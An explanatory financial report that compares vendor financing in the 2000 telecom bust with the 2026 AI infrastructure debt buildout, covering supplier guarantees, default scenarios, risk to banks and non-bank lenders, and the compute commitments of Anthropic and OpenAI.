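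The matched deals, or capacity swaps, at the carriers Global Crossing and Qwest were a separate problem and didn't require supplier loans. If two carriers each pay the other $100 million to use part of its network, neither gains any cash. But each might report $100 million of revenue at once and spread the cost of its purchase over 20 years, at $5 million a year, so both would show a $95 million profit in the first year. The Vindicator's *SEC charges Lucent, execs with fraud* reported that regulators were still investigating accounting at both companies in May 2004.

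### Why did Nortel and Cisco miss the warning signs?

Nortel knew that capital was becoming scarce but badly underestimated the effect. In January 2001, it still expected revenue to grow by 30% that year, and it forecast $8.1 billion for the first quarter, according to CNNMoney's *Nortel meets 4Q target* (2001). Its revenue for the quarter was $6.2 billion, and it blamed the shortfall on tighter capital markets and the slowing US economy, as Tech Monitor reported.

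The collateral did little to protect Nortel. Nortel had extended $150 million of credit to the carrier NETtel, which filed for bankruptcy in October 2000. Two months later, the highest bid for NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. By the end of 2001, Nortel had set aside $887 million for losses on its customer loans, about two-thirds of the amount outstanding. It took charges of $767 million for customer loans and unpaid bills and $750 million for excess inventory in the third quarter of 2001.

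Cisco had much less to lose on loans, but it had built up stocks of equipment and ordered parts in advance because parts had been scarce and demand had kept exceeding its forecasts for most of 2000. When orders suddenly fell, Cisco took a $2.25 billion charge for inventory it did not expect to use, nearly five times its outstanding loans to carriers at the end of 2000. It also announced about 6,000 job cuts.

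But Cisco was never in Lucent's position. Its operations brought in $6.4 billion of cash in fiscal 2001, and it ended the year with $18.5 billion of cash and investments and an unused credit line. A supplier that lends little and holds plenty of cash can evidently survive such a crash, though it can't avoid the fall in orders.

### What survived the crash?

The fiber often outlasted the companies that had paid for it. It lasts for decades, and the equipment at each end largely determines how much data it can carry. Later owners could buy a failed carrier's cables cheaply and add newer electronics to carry much more traffic. Much of the idle fiber came into use as broadband and online video spread. Global Crossing's network, for example, kept running under new owners after the company went bankrupt in 2002, while its original shareholders lost their entire investment.

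The electronics held their value less well. WinStar's liquidators sold about $244 million of Lucent equipment for "pennies on the dollar". Lucent had also nearly finished building a network for One.Tel when the carrier collapsed, and in November 2001 the liquidator agreed that the network belonged to Lucent.

A network can be useful to society and still be a terrible investment for the people who financed it. The later owners did well partly because they paid so little for it.

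### Is AI financing safer?

AI financing looks safer than telecom financing on some important points, but chips are a worse asset to lend against than fiber.

| | Telecom around 2000 | AI in late 2026 | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's revenue | New carriers had few customers | Hyperscalers are very profitable; labs are growing fast, but OpenAI has heavy losses | Safer for hyperscalers, unclear for labs |
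| Supplier's cash and debt | Lucent's operations used up cash | Nvidia generates a lot of cash but has given large guarantees | Safer |
| Use of capacity | Carriers had built too much | Compute is scarce | Safer now, unclear for later sites |
| Life of the asset | Decades for fiber, less for electronics | Decades for buildings, a few years for chips | Riskier |
| Who made the loans | Suppliers, banks and bond investors | Mostly outside lenders, some with supplier guarantees | Unclear |

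Tunguz points out that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $451 billion of operating cash flow in 2024, whereas Lucent's troubled customers were burning borrowed money. The hyperscalers have less cash to spare now, but they could cut spending without going bankrupt, though their suppliers would still suffer. In 2001, about 50 large carriers accounted for 70% of spending on telecom equipment and services, and carriers like these also cut back in the downturn.

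The labs are harder to judge. OpenAI had revenue of $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and, according to The Next Web, $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. No new telecom carrier's revenue grew on anything like that scale. But The Next Web also reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for that quarter, and OpenAI still needs outside money to pay its suppliers, the same dependence that made WinStar so fragile.

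Nvidia rejects the comparison with Lucent. In a November 2025 memo to analysts, it said that it did not rely on vendor financing to increase its revenue, and that its customers paid within months rather than over several years. Its finances are much stronger than Lucent's were. Tunguz notes that it generated $15.4 billion of operating cash in a single quarter in mid-2025, and its sales have grown a lot since then. He also calculated that Nvidia's investments in customers equaled 67% of its annual revenue, but $100 billion of the $110 billion he counted was the planned OpenAI investment, which never became a binding contract.

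However, the memo came before Nvidia's largest guarantees, and a guarantee can expose a supplier to the same loss as a loan. If a customer defaulted on a $10 billion loan and the lender recovered $4 billion, Nvidia would lose $6 billion whether it had made the loan itself or guaranteed all of a bank's loan. Lucent counted guarantees in its customer financing, and they made up $1.4 billion of the $8.1 billion total.

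Nvidia's $118 billion of guarantees equals about 27% of its annual data-center revenue at the latest quarterly rate, close to Lucent's commitments in 2000, which were about 28% of its revenue. But Nvidia can absorb losses far more easily than Lucent could, and most of its guarantees have not yet taken effect. Investors may find it harder to spot trouble early with guarantees than with loans. Lucent's slow collections and negative cash flow were visible in its accounts before the crash, but a guarantor's accounts can look healthy until it has to pay.

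Shares in other companies can also lose value quickly. During fiscal 2001, Cisco's paper gains on its holdings of publicly traded shares fell by $5.76 billion, more than twice its inventory charge. Nvidia has a similar risk on a larger scale.

Today's data centers are much busier than the telecom networks were, though one popular statistic exaggerates the contrast. Tunguz writes that fiber networks in 2000 used less than 0.002% of their capacity. He also says that fiber could carry up to 60,000 times more data, and one divided by 60,000 is about 0.0017%. The percentage therefore seems to be a share of what the fiber could carry in theory, so it doesn't show that carriers had left 99.998% of their working networks idle.

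Microsoft and Amazon reported shortages of AI capacity in 2025, and rising chip rents suggest that the shortage continued into 2026. This is good evidence that companies are using the chips they already have, but weaker evidence that they will need the sites opening in 2028 or 2029, because a shortage can quickly turn into a surplus. Cisco, for example, was short of parts in 2000 and had too many by the following spring.

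AI is at a clear disadvantage to telecom because its main assets don't last as long. A buyer could reuse a failed data center's building, as later carriers reused fiber, but the chips, which account for most of the cost, could be obsolete before demand recovers. Van Nieuwerburgh compares chip financing to aircraft leasing but warns that the value of chips depends more on how AI models develop.

It is less clear whether the change in lenders makes the system safer. Lucent had to supply cash itself when it couldn't sell its loans, while Nvidia and Broadcom leave most of the lending to private-credit funds, insurers, banks and bond investors. Many of these lenders intend to hold the debt for years, so suppliers wouldn't have to fund it if the debt market closed. But labs and neoclouds will need new loans for the next generation of chips, and lending could stop as suddenly as it did for the telecom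 carriers in 2001. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that spreading the debt among more investors changes who holds the risk without reducing the total, and can make it harder to see where losses would fall.

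## Who loses money if demand for AI falls short?

Shareholders would probably lose far more than lenders. According to Hepp's Chicago Booth article, AI-related shares could lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value in a severe slump, while loans and bonds could lose $60 billion to $140 billion. But labs, neoclouds and developers all depend on new borrowing, so even modest credit losses could hurt them if lenders pulled back in response. The lenders most at risk are private-credit funds, which invest largely for pension plans and endowments.

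### What happens when a lab stops paying?

Suppose an SPV spends $10 billion on a data center and chips and rents them to a lab. The SPV's owners put in $1 billion, junior lenders provide $1.5 billion, and senior lenders provide $7.5 billion. A guarantor promises to cover up to $2 billion of the lenders' losses. Then the lab runs out of money and stops paying rent before the SPV has repaid any debt.

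The SPV has no other income, so it looks for a new tenant. If another lab will pay the same rent, the SPV loses only a few months' income. If nobody will, the SPV may have to sell all its assets, and the sale price determines how far the losses go.

| Sale price | Owners lose | Guarantor pays | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9.5bn | $0.5bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $8bn | $1bn | $1bn | $0 | $0 |
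| $6bn | $1bn | $2bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $4bn | $1bn | $2bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |
| $6bn, and the guarantor can't pay | $1bn | $0 | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |

*A hypothetical default, ignoring selling costs and unpaid interest.*

Contracts can change this order. In Anthropic's chip deal, the junior lenders lose money before Broadcom covers any shortfall from a sale. In Ohio, Nvidia has guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power bills, so it would presumably have to start paying before anyone sold the site.

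Many labs rent from a hyperscaler, which may in turn rent the building from a developer. If the lab defaults, the hyperscaler still owes the developer rent, so the developer can keep repaying its lenders and the hyperscaler's shareholders bear the loss. The Federal Reserve said in November 2026 that large technology companies may absorb the losses of weaker firms, and so have more at stake than their balance sheets suggest (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure*, 2026). A neocloud has much less cash than a hyperscaler, so if its lab customer defaulted, it might soon default on its own chip loans.

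A hyperscaler's lease protects the developer's lenders only while it lasts. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers also own data centers, so in a slump they might move work into their own buildings and give up rented ones. The developer could then lose a tenant that can still pay the rent.

### How could one default spread?

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, use the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that work like debt but mostly stay off company balance sheets. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, they warn that a shock could spread if financing vehicles struggle to refinance, private-credit investors become less willing to lend, or lenders call on guarantees.

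A borrower that has never missed a payment can still have trouble refinancing. Suppose a developer has a $7 billion loan coming due on a data center that was worth $10 billion. Another company's default has made investors nervous, and the site is now worth $8 billion. If new lenders will advance only 60% of that, the developer can borrow $4.8 billion and must find the other $2.2 billion elsewhere. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, but Hepp finds that project loans generally come due much sooner than the hyperscalers' own bonds.

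Falling collateral values can also spread losses. When one lender sells used chips cheaply, other lenders learn that their collateral may be worth less. They may lend less against chips of the same kind, which leaves a neocloud with less money for its next order. Hepp expects loans against shares to react fastest, because many require the borrower to add collateral or repay when share prices fall. Project loans usually react later, when the tenant's credit weakens, the borrower breaks a condition of the loan, or the loan comes due.

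*The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), the working paper behind Hepp's article, describes a loop that can amplify these effects. Long-term contracts for compute raise the value of the companies that hold them, which lets those companies borrow and build more. If investors begin to doubt that a large lab will honor its contracts, the loop reverses. Company values fall, lenders offer less, and refinancing gets harder. A cloud provider can count a contract as future sales while its lender counts the same contract as evidence that its loan will be repaid, so doubts about a single lab could affect both.

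### What is wrong-way risk?

A guarantee protects lenders best when the guarantor is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the borrower. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting and its guarantor has a 2% chance of failing. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.2%. But if the same slump could cause both, the guarantor might have a 10% chance of failing when the borrower defaults. The chance of both would then be 1%, five times as high, although neither company is riskier on its own.

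A company that guarantees several labs' obligations could be badly unprepared if it plans only for the expected cost. For example, a chip maker might guarantee $10 billion for each of five labs, each with a 10% chance of default, and have to pay the full amount for any lab that defaults. Its expected cost is $5 billion whether or not the defaults are related. But the chance of having to pay all $50 billion is one in 100,000 if the defaults are unrelated, and one in ten if the labs would all default together.

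Wrong-way risk is greatest for guarantors that earn their money from AI chips. Nvidia and Broadcom would lose sales in the same slump that made their customers default. Google's guarantees for Fluidstack carry less of this risk because Google also has a large advertising business. Most of Nvidia's potential guarantees are for OpenAI, so once the Ohio leases begin, trouble at that one lab could force Nvidia to pay a large amount even without a wider slump.

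The bond insurers that Hepp compares with Broadcom ran into wrong-way risk in 2008. They had guaranteed mortgage-backed securities, and the housing crash brought a wave of claims while destroying confidence in their ability to pay. A guarantor can cause losses without going bankrupt. If Broadcom's credit rating fell sharply, the senior notes in Anthropic's deal would probably fall in price, even if Anthropic was still paying its rent.

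### How large could the credit losses be?

Hepp divides AI infrastructure debt into five main types:

| Type of debt | Approximate amount | What lenders mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520bn | The hyperscaler's whole business |
| Project and data-center loans | $250bn | Rent from a particular site |
| Private credit | $200bn | Varies by deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60bn | Income from specific assets |
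| Loans to specialist compute providers | $35bn | Chips and other pledged assets |

These amounts total about $1.07 trillion. Hepp notes that he estimated the private-credit figure himself, left out leases that hyperscalers have signed but not started, and found no reliable way to measure suppliers' loans and guarantees.

Hepp's stress test assumes that investors sharply reduce what they will pay for AI-related companies. The $10 trillion to $14 trillion fall in share values illustrates a severe case. He does not present it as a forecast or give a probability for it.

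The credit losses are at most about 1% of the share losses, because a falling share price doesn't stop a company from paying its debts. A data center's owner can keep repaying its loan through a stock-market crash if the tenant is financially sound. Hepp expects the strongest hyperscalers mainly to face higher borrowing costs, and their bondholders to suffer few permanent losses.

Losses of $60 billion to $140 billion would be 6–13% of all the debt in the table. If the hyperscalers' bonds lost nothing, the losses would be 11–26% of the other $545 billion. The funds that hold the riskiest parts of that debt would take serious losses, but most lenders would still recover most of their money.

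The result depends on how much debt there is. Van Nieuwerburgh put the debt in off-balance-sheet structures at about $1.4 trillion in October. Losses of 11–26% on that amount would be roughly $150 billion to $360 billion. This is only a rough check, because the two totals may cover different kinds of debt. But AI borrowing is growing fast, and Hepp says the losses could grow with it.

Hepp points to two events in July 2026 that could weaken demand for paid AI capacity. A Chinese lab released a free model that performed nearly as well as the leading US systems, and US lawmakers proposed letting the government shut down the most powerful models. The free model threatens the labs' revenue more clearly than it threatens demand for chips, because running it still requires chips. If customers ran it on rented compute, a neocloud might find new tenants even as some of its old ones failed.

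### Who holds the risky debt?

Hepp expects permanent losses to fall first on private-credit funds and on funds that specialize in AI infrastructure, which get much of their money from pension plans and endowments. Insurers owned by private-equity firms would also lose money, as would investors in business development companies (BDCs), which lend mostly to smaller and private companies.

The Fed similarly listed high-yield bond funds, life insurers, BDCs and other private-debt vehicles as holders of the riskier debt, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). Some of these holders already have problems. 樊 writes in *美联储重磅报告* (2026), a summary of the Fed's report, that BDC prices have fallen, investors are withdrawing more than they put in, and the funds are limiting withdrawals. Leverage at life insurers is also high by historical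 standards. These problems aren't necessarily due to AI, but they leave less room to absorb AI losses.

Traditional insurers and pension funds often hold safer, senior debt. Hepp expects small permanent losses on this debt, though its market value could fall a lot before it matures. An insurer that can hold a bond to maturity might report a large loss and still get all its money back, but one that has to sell during the slump would make the loss permanent.

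A pension fund can also have more exposure to AI than its managers realize. It might own shares in a hyperscaler, part of a data-center fund, a stake in a private-credit fund that lends to neoclouds, and bonds backed by data-center rent. These holdings are in different parts of its portfolio, but all of them could depend on the same few labs continuing to pay.

Van Nieuwerburgh has some evidence that data centers no longer offer much protection against a fall in the wider market. He found that the beta of listed US companies that own data centers, which measures how much their shares tend to move when the market moves, had risen from about 0.5 to about 1. This means that a 10% fall in the market would now typically go with a 10% fall in their shares, compared with 5% before. Over the past three years, the shares have moved as closely with non-AI stocks as with AI stocks.

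This evidence is useful to investors who bought data centers as a safe kind of property, but it has limits. Van Nieuwerburgh used monthly returns from 2018 to 2025 and estimated each beta over 36 months, so his data contain fewer than three non-overlapping periods. The data also cover shares in listed companies, and a lender to a private data center might be fully repaid even if such shares halved in price.

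### Could the losses reach the banks?

Banks are less exposed to the first losses, but they could still lose money. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed put the exposure of the biggest US banking groups at nearly $1 trillion. That total covers utilities, private-credit funds and big technology companies as well as SPVs and data center developers. Much of this exposure has little to do with risky chip lending, and the total doesn't measure expected losses.

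Hepp notes that banks usually hold the more senior debt. Suppose a private-credit fund has made $10 billion of loans, using $7 billion from its investors and $3 billion from a bank. The loans would have to lose more than 70% of their value before the bank lost anything. But a cautious bank would probably reduce its credit line long before that. The fund would then have less to lend to developers and neoclouds, which could make the slump worse even if the bank lost nothing.

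The European Central Bank reached a similar conclusion about euro area banks in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026). It judged that a fall in the value of AI-related assets would not cause these banks large direct losses, but that losses could reach them through their close links with funds, insurers and other non-banks.

Another reason Hepp expects this to look different from 2008 is that many AI infrastructure lenders don't rely heavily on the kind of short-term borrowing that dried up then. Their loans rarely trade, and borrowers can renegotiate in private, so losses might appear over months or years as delayed projects, failed refinancings and gradual cuts in the reported value of funds. Slow losses are less likely to cause a panic, but they make it harder to see how bad things are.

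### Does spreading the debt reduce the risk?

When a bank sells a $1 billion loan to ten investment funds, each fund risks only $100 million. But the borrower is no more likely to repay, and the lenders could still lose $1 billion in total. This is why, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out, spreading the debt doesn't lower the total risk. Lowering that risk requires changing the project itself, such as by waiting for a reliable customer before buying the chips.

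Spreading a loan across several lenders can reduce the damage from a default. Ten funds with little debt might each absorb a $100 million loss, while a single bank with little capital might fail if it lost the full $1 billion, and stop lending to businesses unrelated to AI. The benefit is smaller if the funds have borrowed heavily, or if all ten hold similar loans to the same few labs.

Selling loans could also make the original lending worse. A lender that earns a 1% fee on a $1 billion loan and then sells it makes $10 million, whether or not the borrower repays. The buyer bears any loss, so the lender has less reason to check the borrower carefully. This originate-to-distribute model was common in US mortgage lending before 2008. Gete and Mercader argue in a 2026 working paper, *Datacenter Mortgages and Originate-to-Distribute*, that it is now emerging in data center loans. Van Nieuwerburgh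 cites their paper as early evidence and says that such lenders may become less careful. This doesn't establish whether they have made worse loans, and a wave of defaults would be the clearest test.

### How worried are central banks?

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in December, warned that losses on lending could add to the risks if AI share prices fell. A month later, Aldasoro and colleagues at the BIS judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", though they thought the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. Central banks have since sounded more concerned. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. But it also found that the UK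 financial system had been resilient and that recent shocks had caused only limited spillovers between markets.

The Fed's November report, its first with a section on data-center debt, described the banking system as sound. It counted more than $3 trillion of purchase commitments, guarantees and leases that have not yet started at seven companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom. It separately counted more than $800 billion of debt those companies have already issued. The Bank of England's estimate for hyperscalers is slightly over $4 trillion, including issued debt, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Adding the Fed's two figures brings its total closer to the Bank of England's, but neither total is an estimate of likely losses.

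Fed officials also worry that AI financing is opaque to investors. Governor Michael Barr warned that this can make selloffs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". If investors can't tell which funds have lent to a failing lab, they may pull money out of all of them. Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said complex financing makes it harder to judge the risk that the other party to a deal won't pay, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026).

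Market professionals seem to share the concern. In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 contacts named AI among the main potential shocks to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring. The sample is small, and their concerns included share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks as well as debt.

There is a reasonable case that the system could cope. Van Nieuwerburgh, who is generally wary of these structures, accepts that strong demand, wealthy hyperscalers and large institutional investors may make the system more resilient. He thinks it is premature to call AI infrastructure a systemic risk like past credit booms. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, find that real revenue and high margins support the largest public AI infrastructure companies, and that the weaknesses are mostly in areas such as speculative data-center projects and highly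 valued private labs. They also note that households haven't borrowed heavily for AI as they did for housing. But households own shares, so a $10 trillion fall in the stock market could still reduce their spending.

Investors are best protected when a data center has a long lease to a hyperscaler, and much less protected when it depends on a neocloud or an unprofitable lab. Hyperscalers share some of the same risk, because a few labs account for much of the demand for their AI capacity. The Fed's annual stress test covers large bank holding companies, but not the life insurers and private funds that hold much of the riskier debt.

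## How do labs and their suppliers come to depend on each other?

OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the compute that cloud companies have sold in advance, counting each signed contract at face value (AIStockWire, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, 2026). The labs need this capacity to train and run their models, and the suppliers need the labs' money to pay for the data centers the suppliers are already building. Several suppliers also own part of Anthropic and have agreed to finance it, so if it failed they would lose money on their investment as well as a customer.

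Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to disclose its contracts in a filing before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI has published no such filing, so most figures for its contracts come from its suppliers.

### What has Anthropic promised to pay?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before a US share offering, left the total of the company's commitments blank when it appeared on October 26. An amendment a week later put the total at $895.4 billion, and by November 10 it was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due from 2031 to 2045.

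In some cases, Anthropic wouldn't have to pay all of this. The next table shows its main cloud contracts, with terms from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 – July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
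| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 – April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 – June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | $125–150bn, an estimate | Delivery 2028–2031 | Payments depend on delivery and other conditions |

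*Anthropic leaves the estimate in the last row out of its table of obligations.*

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, all of it take-or-pay. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would owe Google about $21.3 billion more, subject to some adjustments.

The SpaceX contracts are much easier to leave. The first, in May 2026, was for $1.25 billion a month, as Verdict reported. Later contracts will raise the bill to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can cancel until the lock-in periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onward instead of the full $120.5 billion. But SpaceX can also give notice, so Anthropic could lose a large part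 of its compute within three months.

Much of the remaining total is for leases, including those for the TPU racks that Broadcom has backed. Anthropic is also starting a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and manage data centers and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

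Anthropic could keep more freedom by renting compute for short periods, but this is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, equal to about half of its total compute and infrastructure bill. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives this spending and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge as the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

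### Can Anthropic keep up with the payments?

Anthropic has enough money for the next year. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put its IPO at $81.3 billion, but some of that went to existing shareholders. The price and share count that Anthropic (2026) announced imply that the company itself raised about $79.4 billion before fees.

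Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in payments due in the next 12 months. Payments due before the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, which leaves about $381 billion for the following three and a quarter years. That averages $117 billion a year, about 1.7 times the current pace of revenue, and Anthropic has other costs too. The amount Anthropic must pay may be smaller, because these figures probably include SpaceX payments that it could avoid by ending the contract.

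Anthropic could reach that revenue fairly soon if it keeps growing as it has. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than in the second quarter. But the company expects its growth to slow, and it wrote in its filing that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it much less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. Many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future revenue, equal to 15% of the compute and lease payments Anthropic must make in the year after September.

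Customers are likely to spend more than the $10.8 billion. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 1,900 customers had each paid Anthropic over $1 million in the previous 12 months, so it could lose quite a few of them without serious trouble.

A price war would be more dangerous to Anthropic than the loss of individual customers. If competitors forced it to halve its prices and usage stayed the same, its yearly revenue would fall from about $68 billion to $34 billion, but its minimum payments would not change. Anthropic has started offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which passes some of this risk to those customers.

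In December 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company buys compute for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts, so that it could still pay its bills if demand was weak. By this account, growth would be lower than planned in only about one case in ten. However, Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX after he said this. The plan also depends on accurate forecasts, and Anthropic's revenue has grown so fast that the company has little history from which to estimate a bad year.

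### What do the suppliers give Anthropic in return?

Suppliers return some of Anthropic's money by buying its shares. Seven chip and cloud companies committed to buy $26 billion of nonvoting stock in the November offering, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia each committed $10 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners committed the rest. Google's $10 billion would cover about seven months of the average payments Anthropic owes it under their cloud contract.

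Google had already bought about $10 billion of shares in March and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request through 2030. That facility depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, which Anthropic says it has historically exceeded. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026), Google also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price, and any purchase would reduce the facility. If the November purchase used the whole option, about $10 billion of the facility is left.

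Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in April and will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic might therefore have to take on more capacity to get the rest of Amazon's money. Google's money depends on revenue targets instead, so it might be unavailable just when slow sales made Anthropic need it. Outsiders can't tell how demanding these conditions are because, as Rijo found, Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity figures in the published contracts.

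Broadcom's $42 billion credit line is the most restricted of these arrangements, because it covers only the rent on Broadcom's own equipment.

Amazon also holds interest-free loans from 2023 and 2024, with $6.2 billion of principal outstanding at the end of June. It can convert them into stock at about $2.09 or $5.05 per share, depending on the year of the loan. Even at the higher conversion price, a $1 billion loan would become shares worth about $16 billion at the $83 offering price, so Amazon has little reason to ask for repayment.

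If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon could instead use a right called set-off. When the loans come due, Amazon can subtract what Anthropic owes it from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial contracts. Suppose Amazon is owed $6 billion, owes Anthropic $2 billion, and Anthropic can pay other creditors only 30 cents on the dollar. Without set-off, Amazon would recover $1.8 billion but have to pay Anthropic $2 billion. With set-off, it would keep the $2 billion and recover $1.2 billion of the remaining $4 billion it is owed. This gives Amazon more protection than an ordinary lender has, but only up to the amount it owes Anthropic.

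### Do the suppliers control Anthropic?

Anthropic's suppliers own large stakes in the company but have few votes. Technopolis News puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, and Amazon's would reach 23.8% if it converted all its loans. The original agreements limited Amazon to 12% and Google to 14.99%. Either investor can waive its own limit, which may be how Amazon went above 12%, although the 12% and 14.7% figures might also be based on different share counts.

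According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its nonvoting Class N shares are held mainly by "strategic business partners." The co-founders hold 50.1% of the general votes through a separate company, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. Google and Amazon therefore can't use their shares to vote for directors who would buy more services from them.

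This structure has a side effect on disclosure. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that inclusion in the filing's sections on major holders and related parties is based on voting shares. Those sections therefore omit Anthropic's largest supplier relationships, although the terms appear elsewhere in the filing.

Owning shares gives a supplier a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. But ownership doesn't remove the conflict over price. If Amazon owned 20% of Anthropic and charged it an extra $1 billion, Amazon would receive all of it, while the value of its shares might fall by about $200 million. Amazon would lose overall only if the higher price reduced Anthropic's value by several times the extra charge.

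### How much has OpenAI promised?

OpenAI has signed about $730.4 billion of compute contracts, by AIStockWire's count. The largest are roughly $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure cloud. Amazon has $248 billion of contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic together. Anthropic's minimum commitment accounts for $110 billion of that, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI.

These three suppliers account for about $688 billion of OpenAI's $730.4 billion total, which leaves about $42 billion for all the others. That is too little to include the Ohio campus, where Nvidia guarantees up to $105 billion of OpenAI's obligations, so the total is probably incomplete. It may also include maximum amounts that OpenAI never has to spend.

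It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI could avoid paying, because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, and OpenAI's may be just as binding.

OpenAI's spending commitments look large relative to its current revenue. Press reports in 2025 said the Oracle contract would run for about five years, which works out to an average of $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion in the fall of 2026, so revenue would need to grow considerably just to pay Oracle, although the payments will probably start lower and rise as sites open.

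Microsoft has supplied much of OpenAI's compute until now. In July 2026, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examined accounts in which about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) uses Microsoft's annual report, which recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year, or about three months of revenue at the year's average rate. The actual wait for payment was probably shorter, because OpenAI's bills were growing.

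### How much of the cloud backlog depends on two labs?

A cloud provider's backlog is the value of services that customers have ordered but the provider has not yet delivered. At three of the largest providers, one or two labs may account for more than 40% of the backlog.

| Provider | Total backlog | Contracts with the labs | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, fall 2026 | $664bn | OpenAI, $300bn | 45% |
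| Microsoft, end of 2025 | $625bn | OpenAI | 45% |
| Amazon's cloud business, September 2026 | $578bn | OpenAI, $138bn; Anthropic, $110bn | 43% |

*Microsoft gave its own percentage in January 2026. The shares for Oracle and Amazon assume that the full value of each contract is still in the backlog, so they may be too high.*

Backlog is revenue promised over many years. Oracle expects only 13% of its backlog, or about $86 billion, to become revenue within a year (Mark, 2026, *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*). It has to build the data centers before it can collect most of the rest.

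Oracle said in November that it had all the money it needed to build capacity for OpenAI. It had sold shares and bonds, and its plan also includes vendor financing, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that Oracle told investors any media reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong". Oracle's statement covers its ability to build the capacity but gives little information about whether OpenAI can pay for it.

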